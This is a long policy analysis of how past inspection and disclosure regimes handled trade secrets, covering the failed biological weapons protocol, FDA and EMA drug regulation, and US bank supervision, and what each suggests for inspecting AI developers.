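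Some of the mistrust went back to a Russian visit to a Pfizer plant in Indiana in February 1994. Under a 1992 agreement, Russia, Britain and the United States opened biological sites to one another, mainly because the British and American governments suspected that the Soviet weapons programme had continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. Visits to four Russian sites took place in October 1993 and January 1994, according to an answer in the UK Parliament. The State Department coordinated the Pfizer visit and handled it badly, and American drug companies became warier of international inspections. Pfizer had been asked to admit visitors under an agreement between governments that offered the company nothing, while Russia kept British and American visitors out of the areas they most wanted to see. By 1996 the three governments had abandoned the arrangement.

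The chemical industry's experience had been much better. American negotiators invited its trade association to advise them in 1978, long before the chemical treaty was finished, and the association helped write the rules on managed access and confidentiality. It later gave the treaty its "unqualified support", which was crucial in the Senate. White House staff largely kept PhRMA out of the preparations for the biological protocol, and Tucker warned in early 1998 that the resulting hostility could prevent ratification. Governments could now take either approach with AI developers.

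PhRMA and the protocol's supporters were closer than this history suggests. In August 2000 members of PhRMA and of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a group that campaigned for a strong protocol, published a joint paper. In it, Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, report that both groups accepted annual declarations and investigations of suspected violations, with managed access whenever inspectors came on site. They also agreed that American law should

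- let the managers of a private site, not the government, decide how to manage access;
- give owners a part in preparing declarations about their plants, and a veto over submitting them;
- let companies comment on proposed inspectors; and
- bind everyone on site to a confidentiality agreement of the kind the industry already used.

FAS and industry could not agree on visits that were not prompted by an accusation. FAS thought these visits were essential, while industry thought they were not worth the risk to companies' secrets and reputations.

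### Practice visits

Several governments tested that risk through practice visits. Pearson and his co-authors list eleven between 1996 and 2000, nine to vaccine, pharmaceutical and other industrial sites and two to biodefence facilities. The hosts included Britain, Brazil, Australia, Switzerland, Germany and Iran, and observers from other countries watched several visits. Pearson and his co-authors conclude that the kind of visits proposed in the draft posed minimal risk to commercial or national security secrets.

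This is useful evidence about whether visits leak secrets, although most of it comes from governments that wanted the protocol to succeed. It is much weaker evidence about whether visits detect cheating, because visiting a willing host with nothing to hide can't show whether visitors would catch a host that was cheating.

The United States could have helped answer both questions. A 1999 law required the government to run trial inspections at companies, government sites and universities and to analyze their benefits and risks. CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), a report from a Washington research institute, says that both the Clinton and Bush administrations ignored the law. American officials therefore judged the inspections without evidence from these trials.

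### The statement of 25 July 2001

At the Ad Hoc Group's July 2001 session, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating countries supported Tóth's text as the basis for an agreement. Then the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States could not support it "even with changes" (*U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"*, State Department, International Information Programs, 2001).

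Mahley mainly argued that the chemical treaty was the wrong model. Chemical weapons ingredients come from a limited number of recognizable plants, so inspectors can list the plants and visit them regularly. But thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites could be relevant to biological weapons, and the list changes constantly. The protocol would cover an almost random selection of these sites, inspectors would visit a random selection of those covered, and most visits would go to countries that were unlikely to cheat.

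He also said the draft's safeguards could not rule out unacceptable risks to proprietary information, because so many features of a biological plant are sensitive. A company would have to use its right to conceal things so often that it would look suspicious, and a rival or hostile government could exploit this by making unfounded allegations. These would damage the company's business before it could clear its name. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme, so he thought it also had the most to lose from disclosure.

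Other complaints had little to do with inspection. Mahley said that parts of the text conflicted with conditions for Senate approval, and that some countries were using the talks to attack export controls on biological equipment. One delegation had asked that week to remove all references to confidential proprietary information, arguing that only a few advanced countries cared about it.

Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that an internal American review had found 37 problems with the draft. Most delegations saw no point in continuing without the United States. They could not finish a report on their work because they disagreed about whether it should blame the Americans.

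### How protection became an argument against inspection

Secrecy objections damaged the protocol indirectly. Negotiators wanted inspectors to visit commercial plants because such plants can make weapons. PhRMA asked for tight limits on these visits, and the Defense, Energy and Commerce departments also wanted a less intrusive system. The White House's January 1998 position excluded random visits and required a majority vote before any challenge inspection. European governments kept random visits in the draft, but only the few short ones described above, with managed access throughout. The United States also persuaded the other negotiators to reduce the number of biodefence and production sites that countries would have to declare.

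Each concession to secrecy made the inspections weaker, and Mahley then said that routine visits would have "almost no chance of discovering anything useful" at a guilty site. But any attempt to strengthen the inspections revived the objection about secrets. He ruled out more access because "trying to do more would simply raise the risk to legitimate United States activities".

Biodefence is the clearest example. Mahley complained that gaps in the declarations would let a cheating country hide work in undeclared laboratories, and that closing the gaps would expose American secrets. Pearson and colleagues point out that the United States had itself asked for a system in which countries declared only their larger biodefence sites in full.

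One serious objection to this account is that no version of the protocol would have worked. Mahley said that the government had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and found that even those would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. If he was right, industry's demands did no harm. But the government made that judgment without the required trials, and intrusive inspection did produce useful information in the case of the Iraqi growth medium.

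An AI agreement could fail in the same way. Developers might persuade negotiators to exclude weights, training data and most logs from inspection. A government could then fairly say that the remaining checks would not catch a secret training run. Negotiators would do better to test how each proposed protection for secrets affects detection before writing it into the treaty, rather than wait until the end to test the whole package.

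### Who was responsible

Industry pressure explains part of the outcome. The American position of 1998 reflected PhRMA's demand for a vote before any challenge inspection and its dislike of random visits, though the White House chose a lower threshold for the vote than PhRMA wanted. But a year before the rejection, PhRMA's representatives were still discussing how to put a protocol into American law. They wanted a weaker agreement, and there is little sign that they needed the talks to fail.

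In September 2000, Mahley himself told a congressional subcommittee that inspections under the chemical treaty had not compromised sensitive military or commercial information, and that he was confident biology would have equal protection by the time a protocol took effect. In his speech ten months later, he did not explain what had changed. If trade secrets had been the decisive problem, the United States would probably also have asked for better safeguards instead of rejecting the text even with changes.

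Military and intelligence secrecy probably mattered more than the speech suggested. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ production plant in Nevada to see how easily terrorists could build one. The government described this work as defensive, but inspectors might have disagreed, so the agencies involved had good reason to prefer a treaty without inspectors.

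Doubts about effectiveness were at least partly sincere. Mahley had already argued in *Statement of U.S. Representative Donald A. Mahley* (1994) that each verification system must fit the weapon it controls, and many Pentagon officials thought the convention could not be verified at all. Pearson and colleagues reply that the United States should have compared the protocol with having none, which leaves governments with only press reports, intelligence estimates and patchy voluntary declarations. They argue that even modest visits would improve on that. They add that the negotiators wanted declarations of only the most relevant sites, of which Canada expected to declare 30 to 50 and the five Nordic countries about 50 between them.

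They are right about the choice of comparison, since a treaty can be worth having even if it misses some cheats. They are less convincing on deterrence, where they rate the random visits as "good" based on their own assessment. A government could also reasonably worry that a clean report from a weak inspection would reassure people more than it should.

The last explanation is that the Bush administration disliked this kind of treaty. Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated policy on biological weapons in Clinton's White House, disagreed, saying the Clinton administration would have "embraced" the protocol. Nobody can settle that now, but the United States had shown little enthusiasm before 2001. By Pearson and colleagues' count, it had submitted 16 of more than 450 working papers.

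The fairest assessment seems to be that of a 2007 academic article on the drug industry's role. It finds that industry's demands for managed access weakened the inspections and added to officials' doubts, but holds the government mostly responsible. Any industry will try to limit regulation, and governments have to decide how much weight its objections deserve. The trade secrets objection also gave officials a respectable public reason for a decision that several agencies favoured on other grounds.

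### An inspection designed by industry scientists

Three years later, a group from the same industry argued that the inspections could work. CSIS had asked 14 scientists and managers, most of them with long careers at drug and biotechnology companies, to plan trial inspections at American plants. They did not think the task was easy. One of them, a veteran of the chemical treaty talks, guessed that chemical weapons would be 10 to 100 times as hard to monitor as nuclear weapons, and biological weapons 100 to 1,000 times as hard.

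Their inspectors would spend five days at a plant, compared with two under the draft protocol. They would begin with a tour that included the collection of microbial strains, then read records, interview staff and check the answers against one another. Throughout, they would look for departures from normal scientific and industrial practice and ask whether the plant made sense as a business. Years of consistent purchase orders, staffing and sales are harder for a weapons programme to fake than a label on a tank.

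The plan protects secrets mainly by limiting the evidence the team collects. Companies could black out confidential data unrelated to the treaty, and everyone on the team would sign the plant's own confidentiality agreement. The only automatic sample would be of the finished product, which reveals much less than a sample from the fermentor because the company already sells it. An independent ombudsman would observe everything and write a separate evaluation.

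CSIS counts 16 similarities between this plan and the FDA's practice. The scientists found that their trials would be more of a burden than an FDA inspection in only two ways, the larger team and possibly the longer visit. This weakens the industry's claim that such visits were intolerable. But the scientists were speaking only for themselves, and their trials were still a proposal. The plan also depends on highly skilled inspectors, and on companies not blacking out the information inspectors most need.

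### Biological weapons verification in 2026

The convention still has no inspectors. In 2022 its members created the BWC Working Group to strengthen it, and the group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) includes compliance and verification among seven areas for new measures. The draft also notes that the new group's work does not affect the mandate governments agreed for the old Ad Hoc Group in 1994, so that mandate formally survives. Dando and Whitby (2025), who took part in the efforts of the 1990s as outside experts, thought rapid progress unlikely.

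Progress has been slow. The working group did not finish in 2025 and went into an eighth session with another revised draft, in which green highlighting marks the text that delegations have already agreed, CBW Events reports. In a United Nations transcript, the Brazilian chairman asks Russia whether it could accept all of a paragraph except the words "by consensus". The Russian delegate suggested going step by step, and the chairman marked the paragraph green without those words. The next passage concerned a body to review scientific developments, a much less intrusive measure than inspecting drug plants.

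On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the working group that the convention has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also warned that AI and biotechnology are making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons.

In September 2025, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. He did not explain how it would work, and Guterres's message implies that no such system was in place more than a year later. AI could help by comparing declarations with trade data and scientific publications, or by reading a company's records on site and passing on only the suspicious parts. But it would still need access to the records, and the 2001 dispute was about who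 could see them.

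## Drug regulation: full disclosure to the agency, limited disclosure to everyone else

Drug companies that objected to short visits by treaty inspectors send their own regulators the full recipe for every new medicine, because they cannot sell a new drug in the United States without FDA approval and the FDA will not approve it without the data. In return, the law forbids officials to pass on the companies' secrets. The FDA takes copies of nearly everything and relies on this legal duty of secrecy, much as bank supervisors do, whereas managed access protects secrets mainly by keeping them out of inspectors' sight or at the site.

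### What a company hands over

An application for a new drug must contain full reports of the studies on animals and people, the drug's exact composition, and a full description of how and where the company makes it. Companies usually also submit data on individual patients, so the FDA's statisticians can redo the analysis instead of trusting the company's summary.

The U.S. Code forbids anyone to use a secret method or process learned in this way for personal advantage, or to reveal it to anyone except health department officials and, where relevant, a court. A first offence is punishable by up to a year in prison. The Trade Secrets Act, which covers federal employees generally, sets the same maximum prison term and also requires that offenders be removed from their jobs.

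These penalties did not stop Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist, from looking up pending decisions in an internal database and trading shares based on them. He made about $3.7 million, and in 2012 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison for securities fraud and false statements. Penalties also do not protect the files from hackers. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which reviews drugs for the European Union, disclosed a cyberattack. The hackers took documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine, some of which later appeared online.

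Stealing a drug recipe does less damage than stealing model weights would, because a rival with the recipe still needs a factory and its own approval before it can sell anything. A secrecy law that protects drug recipes well enough may therefore be too weak for weights, though it could suit training logs and test results.

### What factory inspectors may see

The FDA also checks whether a factory works the way the application describes. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, inspectors may enter at reasonable times after showing their credentials and a written notice. At a drug factory, they may examine everything that bears on a possible violation, including records, processes and controls. Before leaving, they must give the owner a receipt for any samples they take.

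The same law excludes financial, pricing, sales, personnel and research data from inspection, with some exceptions. Inspectors may see shipment records, which help them trace a bad batch, the qualifications of technical staff, and research data that the company has to report to the FDA anyway. Congress seems to have based these rules on relevance, since inspectors may examine the manufacturing process but not a price list, even though the process is far more valuable and many customers have seen the price list. A similar rule for AI developers would exclude their revenue and salaries from inspection but not their training code.

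The agency may ask a drug factory for records before or instead of a visit, if it describes what it wants and gives a reason. A December 2022 amendment clarified that inspectors can also visit the places that ran a drug's clinical trials, copy the records and examine the electronic systems that hold them.

For some medical devices, a manufacturer can choose an outside firm from an FDA list to do the inspection. The firm must have no financial ties to the manufacturer and must keep what it learns confidential from everyone except the FDA. The FDA audits these firms periodically, which is necessary because a firm that the manufacturer picks has a reason to be lenient.

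A company that refuses entry to an FDA inspector commits a crime. Since 2012 the law has also treated a drug as adulterated, and therefore illegal to sell, if its maker delays, denies or limits an inspection. This gives FDA inspectors much more power than chemical weapons inspectors, who can only report an obstructive host to other governments. FDA inspectors rarely have to argue about trade secrets before entering a factory, because the company would lose sales during the dispute.

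### Drug master files

Many drug makers buy their active ingredients from other companies. The FDA has to know how the supplier makes the ingredient, but the supplier may not want its customer to know, since the customer could copy the process or take it to a cheaper competitor. The supplier can instead send the details directly to the FDA in a drug master file. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lets the supplier authorize customers to rely on the file without showing it to them.

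*Letters of Authorization* (Johnson, 2026), an FDA training presentation, uses the example of an invented supplier, API by Scotty, that sells an ingredient named dilithium crystals to an invented drug maker, Drugs Are Us. Scotty files a description of its process and factories with FDA. According to the agency's guideline, *Drug Master Files* (1989), officials assign the file a number if it meets minimum requirements for format and content. They never approve or disapprove the file itself, and they review its technical contents only once someone's application depends on it.

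Scotty then signs a letter of authorization that names the file, the customer and the information the customer may rely on. One copy goes to the file and another to Drugs Are Us, which includes it in its application. Each customer needs a separate letter, and according to Johnson, the agency will not review the file without one.

Now the FDA's reviewers can read about the crystals. If they find a gap, they write to Scotty with the details and tell Drugs Are Us only the general subject of the problem. Scotty also has to warn its customers well before it changes anything relevant, so they can update their applications.

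The arrangement can hurt the customer. In Johnson's example, Scotty adds a second factory to its file, and the FDA has never inspected that factory. The FDA assumes that a customer uses everything in the file, so it turns down the application from Drugs Are Us, which buys only from the first factory. A new letter that names the first factory solves the problem, but Drugs Are Us has lost time because of a factory it may not have known about.

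European regulators give the customer more. EMA's *Guideline on Active Substance Master File Procedure* (2018) splits the file into an open part, which the drug maker receives, and a closed part for regulators only. If Scotty sold its crystals in Europe, it would divide the information roughly like this:

| Subject | Open part, for Drugs Are Us and regulators | Closed part, for regulators only |
|---|---|---|
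| Manufacturing process | Flow chart and short description | Temperatures, reaction conditions and details of each step |
| Raw materials and development of the process | Nothing | Everything |
| Impurities | Those the drug maker may have to control | Those tied to the process, if Scotty shows that nobody needs to control them in the finished ingredient |
| Quality of the ingredient | Limits, test methods and batch results | Reasons for the limits that would reveal the process |
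| Shelf life | All stability data | Nothing |

Drugs Are Us must keep the open part confidential too. The open part has to contain enough information for Drugs Are Us to take full responsibility for its product, and regulators can order Scotty to move information into it. The American guideline doesn't divide the information into open and closed parts, so what Drugs Are Us learns in the United States depends largely on its contract with Scotty.

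The EMA does not allow these master files for biological ingredients. Tests on a finished biological ingredient cannot establish its quality without extensive knowledge of how the supplier made it, so a drug maker that has not seen the process cannot take responsibility for the ingredient. Similarly, tests of a finished AI model reveal little about what went into its training. A regulator could still use a master file to examine a model that one company supplies to another, but the company building a product on that model would rely heavily on the regulator's judgment.

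Regulators can miss dangers in the processes that companies disclose to them. In 2012 the Chinese supplier Zhejiang Huahai changed how it made valsartan, a blood pressure drug. The new process produced small amounts of NDMA, a probable carcinogen, but nobody raised the alarm until 2018, when companies recalled valsartan in more than 20 countries. Regulators had access to descriptions of the process and did not see the danger, while drug makers had much less information. Someone might have noticed it if more people had been able to read those descriptions, although the chemistry was not obvious and the usual purity tests did not cover NDMA.

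### Tamiflu

Secrecy towards outsiders did more harm in the case of Tamiflu, Roche's influenza drug. Governments stockpiled it for a possible pandemic, and Britain alone spent £424 million. They hoped it would prevent pneumonia and keep people out of hospital. A main source of that hope was a 2003 article by Kaiser and colleagues, which pooled ten Roche-funded trials and reported that Tamiflu cut hospital admissions by more than half. Only two of the ten trials had appeared in journals.

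In 2009 the Japanese paediatrician Keiji Hayashi pointed this out to the Cochrane Collaboration, a network of researchers who review medical evidence. Its reviewers asked Roche for the data. Roche offered access under a confidentiality agreement, but the reviewers would have had to keep the agreement itself secret, and they refused. That December Roche publicly promised the full study reports, but it did not deliver them until 2013. In the meantime the reviewers got some of the reports from the EMA through a request for public documents.

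Jefferson and colleagues published the new Cochrane review in April 2014. It covered 20 Tamiflu trials with 9,623 participants. In adults the drug shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and made nausea and vomiting more common. The reviewers found no reduction in hospital admissions and no reliable evidence on pneumonia.

Dobson and colleagues disagreed. Their 2015 analysis, which Roche helped fund, counted only patients with confirmed influenza and found that 0.6 percent of those on Tamiflu went to hospital, compared with 1.7 percent on placebo. In 2023 Hanula and colleagues pooled 15 trials in outpatients and again found no clear reduction in hospital admissions. The drug may still help some patients, but governments decided on their stockpiles when almost nobody outside Roche and the regulators could check the claim.

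The FDA, whose reviewers had the trial data, had not accepted the claim that Tamiflu prevented serious bacterial complications, and the American label said there was no evidence for it. Full disclosure helped the agency reach the right conclusion, but health officials elsewhere, including at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, kept citing the more optimistic claim. An AI regulator that reads a developer's records in confidence could likewise reach the right conclusion while other agencies and customers rely on the developer's announcements.

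### Europe starts publishing trial reports

Researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen asked the EMA in 2007 for trial reports on two slimming drugs. The agency refused, citing the companies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU bodies, had the disputed reports inspected and concluded in 2010 that they contained no commercial secrets. The EMA gave way and began to release trial reports on request. Because a neutral official could read the files first, the dispute could be settled without showing them to the researchers or the public.

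In 2013, two American companies sued the EMA to block the release of reports on their drugs, which the competitors UCB and Boehringer Ingelheim had requested. AbbVie's suit concerned Humira, then the world's best-selling drug, and InterMune's concerned Esbriet, a lung medicine. A judge ordered the EMA to withhold the reports for the time being, but a higher court set those orders aside in November 2013. AbbVie withdrew its suit in April 2014 after the two sides agreed on redactions, and InterMune's suit also ended without a ruling on whether the EMA could release the reports.

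Meanwhile the EMA decided to publish reports without waiting for requests. It adopted Policy 0070 in October 2014 for applications submitted from January 2015, and the first reports went online in October 2016. A company may propose redactions, but it has to explain how publishing each passage would harm its legitimate economic interests. The agency decides whether to accept them, and it generally does not treat clinical results as confidential. Companies also have to remove or alter details that could identify patients.

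In the first year the EMA published about 1.3 million pages and accepted commercial redactions on roughly 0.01 percent of them. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, governments can freely mark any information as confidential. The European figure suggests that companies can defend few of their secrecy claims about clinical results when they must argue them line by line. This does not apply to manufacturing secrets, because the policy does not cover those parts of an application.

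On 22 January 2020 the European Court of Justice settled the main legal question, ruling that a company must show how releasing specific passages of a trial report would harm it. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not merely hypothetical. The case concerned Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. Its maker, PTC Therapeutics, argued that the whole trial report was confidential. The EMA had removed some passages, including descriptions of laboratory methods and discussions with the FDA about trial design, and wanted to release the rest. The court ruled for the EMA, although one of its legal advisers had recommended a general presumption in favour of secrecy.

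Publication takes a lot of work. The EMA suspended publication in 2018 while moving from London to Amsterdam after the Brexit vote, restarted it for Covid medicines in 2020, and did not resume it for other new medicines until 2023.

### The FDA's rejection letters

The FDA kept more of its files confidential. When it decides not to approve an application, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the reasons. For years it left companies to announce these decisions themselves. *An Incomplete Response*, a Life Science Leader column by the transparency advocate Josh Morrison, describes how FDA researchers compared 61 such letters with the companies' press releases in 2015. The releases mentioned only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons. When the FDA had asked for a new trial of safety or efficacy, companies left that out about 40 percent of the time, according to the FDA.

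In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters about drugs it had since approved. Most were already public, as FDA Law Blog's *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (2025) pointed out. The bigger change came that September, when the FDA posted 89 more and promised to release new letters promptly, including those about drugs it had not approved. It would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details but keep company names. *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, found that the agency often redacts manufacturing details heavily and clinical shortcomings much less.

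The legal basis for releasing such letters was weak. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the FDA will not disclose even the existence of an application before approval, unless it is already public. According to CSPI (2026), a consumer group that favours publication, the agency had previously held that it would have to change its regulations before releasing the letters.

On 20 April 2026, a law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) reports the petition's finding that at least 36 of 127 published rejection letters for unapproved drugs revealed applications that nobody had publicly acknowledged. The petition also identified four letters containing detailed clinical information, which it described as highly sensitive. It asked the FDA to stop publishing the letters, or at least to warn companies first and give them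 ten days to object, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*. The FDA already warns companies when someone requests their documents under the Freedom of Information Act.

The agency paused publication that month, and the health department confirmed the pause in July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. Days later the FDA posted 14 more letters. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* describes a plan to propose a rule in October 2026 that would give the commissioner more discretion to release the letters. On 2 October the agency still promised to be as forthcoming as possible, in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (FDA, 2026). By 12 November it seemed to have paused publication again, according to Liu (2026), *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review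 program, complete response letter disclosures*.

Trade secrets may not have been the main obstacle to publication in earlier years. Scott Gottlieb, who considered publishing the letters when he ran the FDA, later wrote that the problem "was never industry objections; it was FDA resources", because redaction would take so many people. AI could now do much of that work, though an official would still be responsible for any mistaken disclosure, which could not be undone.

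### When publication becomes a taking

The petition also argues that publishing a trade secret would be a "taking". The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays the owner. The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision.

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for its pesticides and submitted it to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A 1978 amendment to the pesticide law let the EPA publish much of this data and use it when evaluating competitors' products. The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. Whether the government had taken them depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it submitted the data, which differed by submission date.

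- **Before 22 October 1972** the pesticide law did not promise secrecy, so disclosure would not be a taking.
- **From then until 30 September 1978** the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and promised not to disclose them. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- **From 1 October 1978** the law stated in advance what the EPA could use and publish. A company that submitted data anyway, in order to sell its pesticide, had accepted those terms.

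Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not stop publication on this ground. It could only claim compensation afterwards.

The situation with the rejection letters looks most like the middle period, because companies applied under rules that promised confidentiality. But those rules were regulations, not a statute, and Dickos and Butler note that the petition does not specifically accuse the FDA of having published a trade secret so far. A claim for compensation would probably require a published trade secret.

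A legislature that wants AI developers to submit training records should settle the terms of publication before they submit any. But there are limits to what it can demand. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish them. Massachusetts had announced its terms in advance, but it offered the companies little in return except permission to keep selling a legal product.

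### Does disclosure reduce investment?

Industry's broader objection is that companies will spend less on research if rivals can learn from it for free. The FDA had said that its letters would help companies avoid approaches that don't work, and the 2026 petition treats this as an admission that the letters help competitors find shortcuts. The petition also says that bad publicity could lead a company to give up on a drug it might have fixed.

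Rivals value trial reports, since drug companies made the requests that led to the AbbVie, InterMune and PTC cases. But a rival cannot simply use a published report to get a copy approved. The European Union bars generic drug makers from relying on the original company's data for eight years after approval, and the United States has similar periods of five years for most new chemical drugs and twelve for biological ones. Protection is weaker in countries that might accept a published report as evidence, which is a fair reason for concern.

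There seems to be little direct evidence on how disclosure affects research spending. Analysts told BioSpace that investors saw the first American releases as "unanimously positive", and its article *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA’s Real-Time CRL Disclosures* explains that the letters give investors a better view of the FDA's decisions. But investors may like the information and still put less money into drugs whose failures will become public. Europe's experience doesn't settle the question either. Companies have kept applying for approval there since 2015, so they evidently value the market more than the secrecy, but they develop drugs for the whole world, and nobody can observe the projects they decided not to start.

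Publication could also save money and spare patients from trials that were never likely to work, because without it several companies may pay to test the same failed approach. The investment argument is most convincing for manufacturing methods and for plans a company has not yet carried out. It is much weaker for evidence on whether a drug already on sale works, which governments needed when they were buying Tamiflu.

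## Financial supervision: resident examiners and the dispute over trading source code

The FDA reviews one drug at a time, while bank supervisors monitor an entire company year-round. Three federal agencies share this work in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises most of the remaining state banks. Banks let these agencies see almost everything, but firms that trade by computer successfully opposed a much narrower demand for access to their source code (the text of a program as programmers write it).

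### What examiners can see

Federal law lets an OCC examiner make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. The examiner needs no warrant or particular suspicion. Most banks get a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months if they are small and healthy. The largest banks have resident examiners, who work there year-round.

SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), a guide from the securities industry's trade association, lists merger plans, board papers, trading data, employees' pay and known weaknesses in computer systems among the items financial regulators ask for. According to the guide, regulators already ask for AI models too, along with their data sources and the records of how the bank validated them. However, a bank's fraud detection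 model is worth far less to a thief than a leading AI developer's weights.

Resident examiners can learn things that a request for documents would miss. At an AI developer, they might hear which model the engineers actually use, or why a safety manager resigned. But examiners who work beside the same bankers for years may become reluctant to challenge them. In 2014 journalists published recordings that Carmen Segarra had secretly made while she was a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. On the tapes, some of her colleagues sounded hesitant to press the bank.

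### Lawyers' papers

Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep confidential exchanges with its lawyers out of court. The company normally loses this protection if it shows the exchanges to an outsider, and most American courts apply this rule even if the outsider is the government. The law firm K&L Gates cites a 2012 appeals court ruling that such disclosure waives the privilege "as to the world at large".

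Congress made an exception for banks. Under section 1828(x) of title 12 of the US Code, a bank that gives privileged papers to its supervisor keeps the privilege against everyone else. Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* explains that banks would otherwise have to choose between complying with their regulators and protecting the papers. Without the exception, a frank legal memo about badly sold mortgages could pass from an examiner to the customers' lawyers.

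The exception covers what happens after a bank hands over privileged papers, but lawyers still disagree about whether the bank must hand them over. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* tells in-house lawyers that bank regulators can interview them in full and examine their records. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Banking Regulators Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney Client Privilege* disagrees, and SIFMA wants regulators to let banks withhold privileged papers. Both speak for banks, but their argument is reasonable because the law that gives regulators general power to examine a bank does not mention privilege.

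A similar exception could reduce AI developers' fear of lawsuits. After a serious incident, the company's lawyers may write the most candid account, and the exception would let an inspector read it without making it available to plaintiffs. The exception would not protect the incident logs, because they are ordinary business records that plaintiffs can demand from the company whether or not an inspector has seen them.

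### Binding the bank to silence

Confidential supervisory information is what a bank supervisor learns or writes in an examination. Officials must keep it secret, much as they do at the FDA. One criminal law (OpenJurist, *18 USC 1906*) applies specifically to examiners who disclose the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for their loans.

More unusually, the bank must also keep the supervisor's findings secret. An older version of the Federal Reserve's rule, *Confidential Information Made Available to Supervised Institutions*, provides that supervisory information about a bank "may be made available" to that bank, so a bank holds even the report on its own condition by permission. The report includes a rating from 1 (best) to 5. A drug company can describe an FDA rejection to investors in favorable terms, but a bank may not advertise a good rating or complain publicly about a bad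 one. It can still publish its own accounts, because the secrecy covers the supervisor's conclusions and not the bank's ordinary business records.

The main reason for this rule is that depositors can demand their money at once, while the bank has lent it out for years. News of a bad rating could set off a run and cause the failure that supervisors were trying to prevent. This reason does not apply to AI developers, because they do not face bank runs. A narrower duty of silence might still make sense. For example, if an inspector finds a way to steal a developer's model weights, nobody should publish it before the developer has fixed the problem.

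The duty of silence is also inconvenient for banks, which may need permission to discuss supervisory findings with a business partner or adviser. In the summer of 2026 the FDIC and OCC proposed to let banks share such information without prior approval in some circumstances, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). The agencies took comments until 5 October. The OCC's proposed definition of this information remains wide, covering examination reports, supervisory letters, internal memos and even testimony about supervision, according to the firm's *Monthly Deposits* (2026).

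### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023. Its assets had grown from $71 billion to $211 billion in two years, and it had invested heavily in long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, so its customers had good reason to pull their money out quickly. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning.

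Supervisors had known about many of the bank's problems for more than a year. In November 2021 they sent it six findings about how it managed the risk of running short of cash. They criticized its board and risk management in May 2022. In August they lowered its governance rating and started preparing an enforcement agreement, but they had not finished it when the bank failed. By then the bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

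Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review. It blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had done too little about the ones they identified. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official who led the review, wrote that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*). Barr also thought that a change in the agency's policy had lowered standards and made supervision less effective. The banking blogger bankregblog considered conclusions of this kind the most interesting in the review, but also the vaguest (*The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*).

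Examiners therefore had the access they needed and did not use it well. The bank's annual report disclosed about $15 billion in unrealized bond losses, nearly as much as its equity, so outsiders could see part of the problem too. But they could not see that supervisors had found the bank badly run and then taken months to act, so they could not press the supervisors to act faster. Shearman's *The regulatory post-mortem reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* notes that supervisory documents about the bank came out only with the review.

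Publishing the findings in August 2022 might have made things worse, because with so many uninsured deposits, the run could have come seven months earlier. A better remedy would be a second body that can read the same files under the same duty of secrecy and ask why the supervisors are slow. The United States already has such a body, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The criminal law on examiners also covers its staff when they read bank examination reports. Its oversight did not save Silicon Valley Bank, probably because an auditor of the whole government cannot follow every bank as events unfold. An AI inspectorate would have fewer companies to cover, so a small permanent team could check the inspectorate's work.

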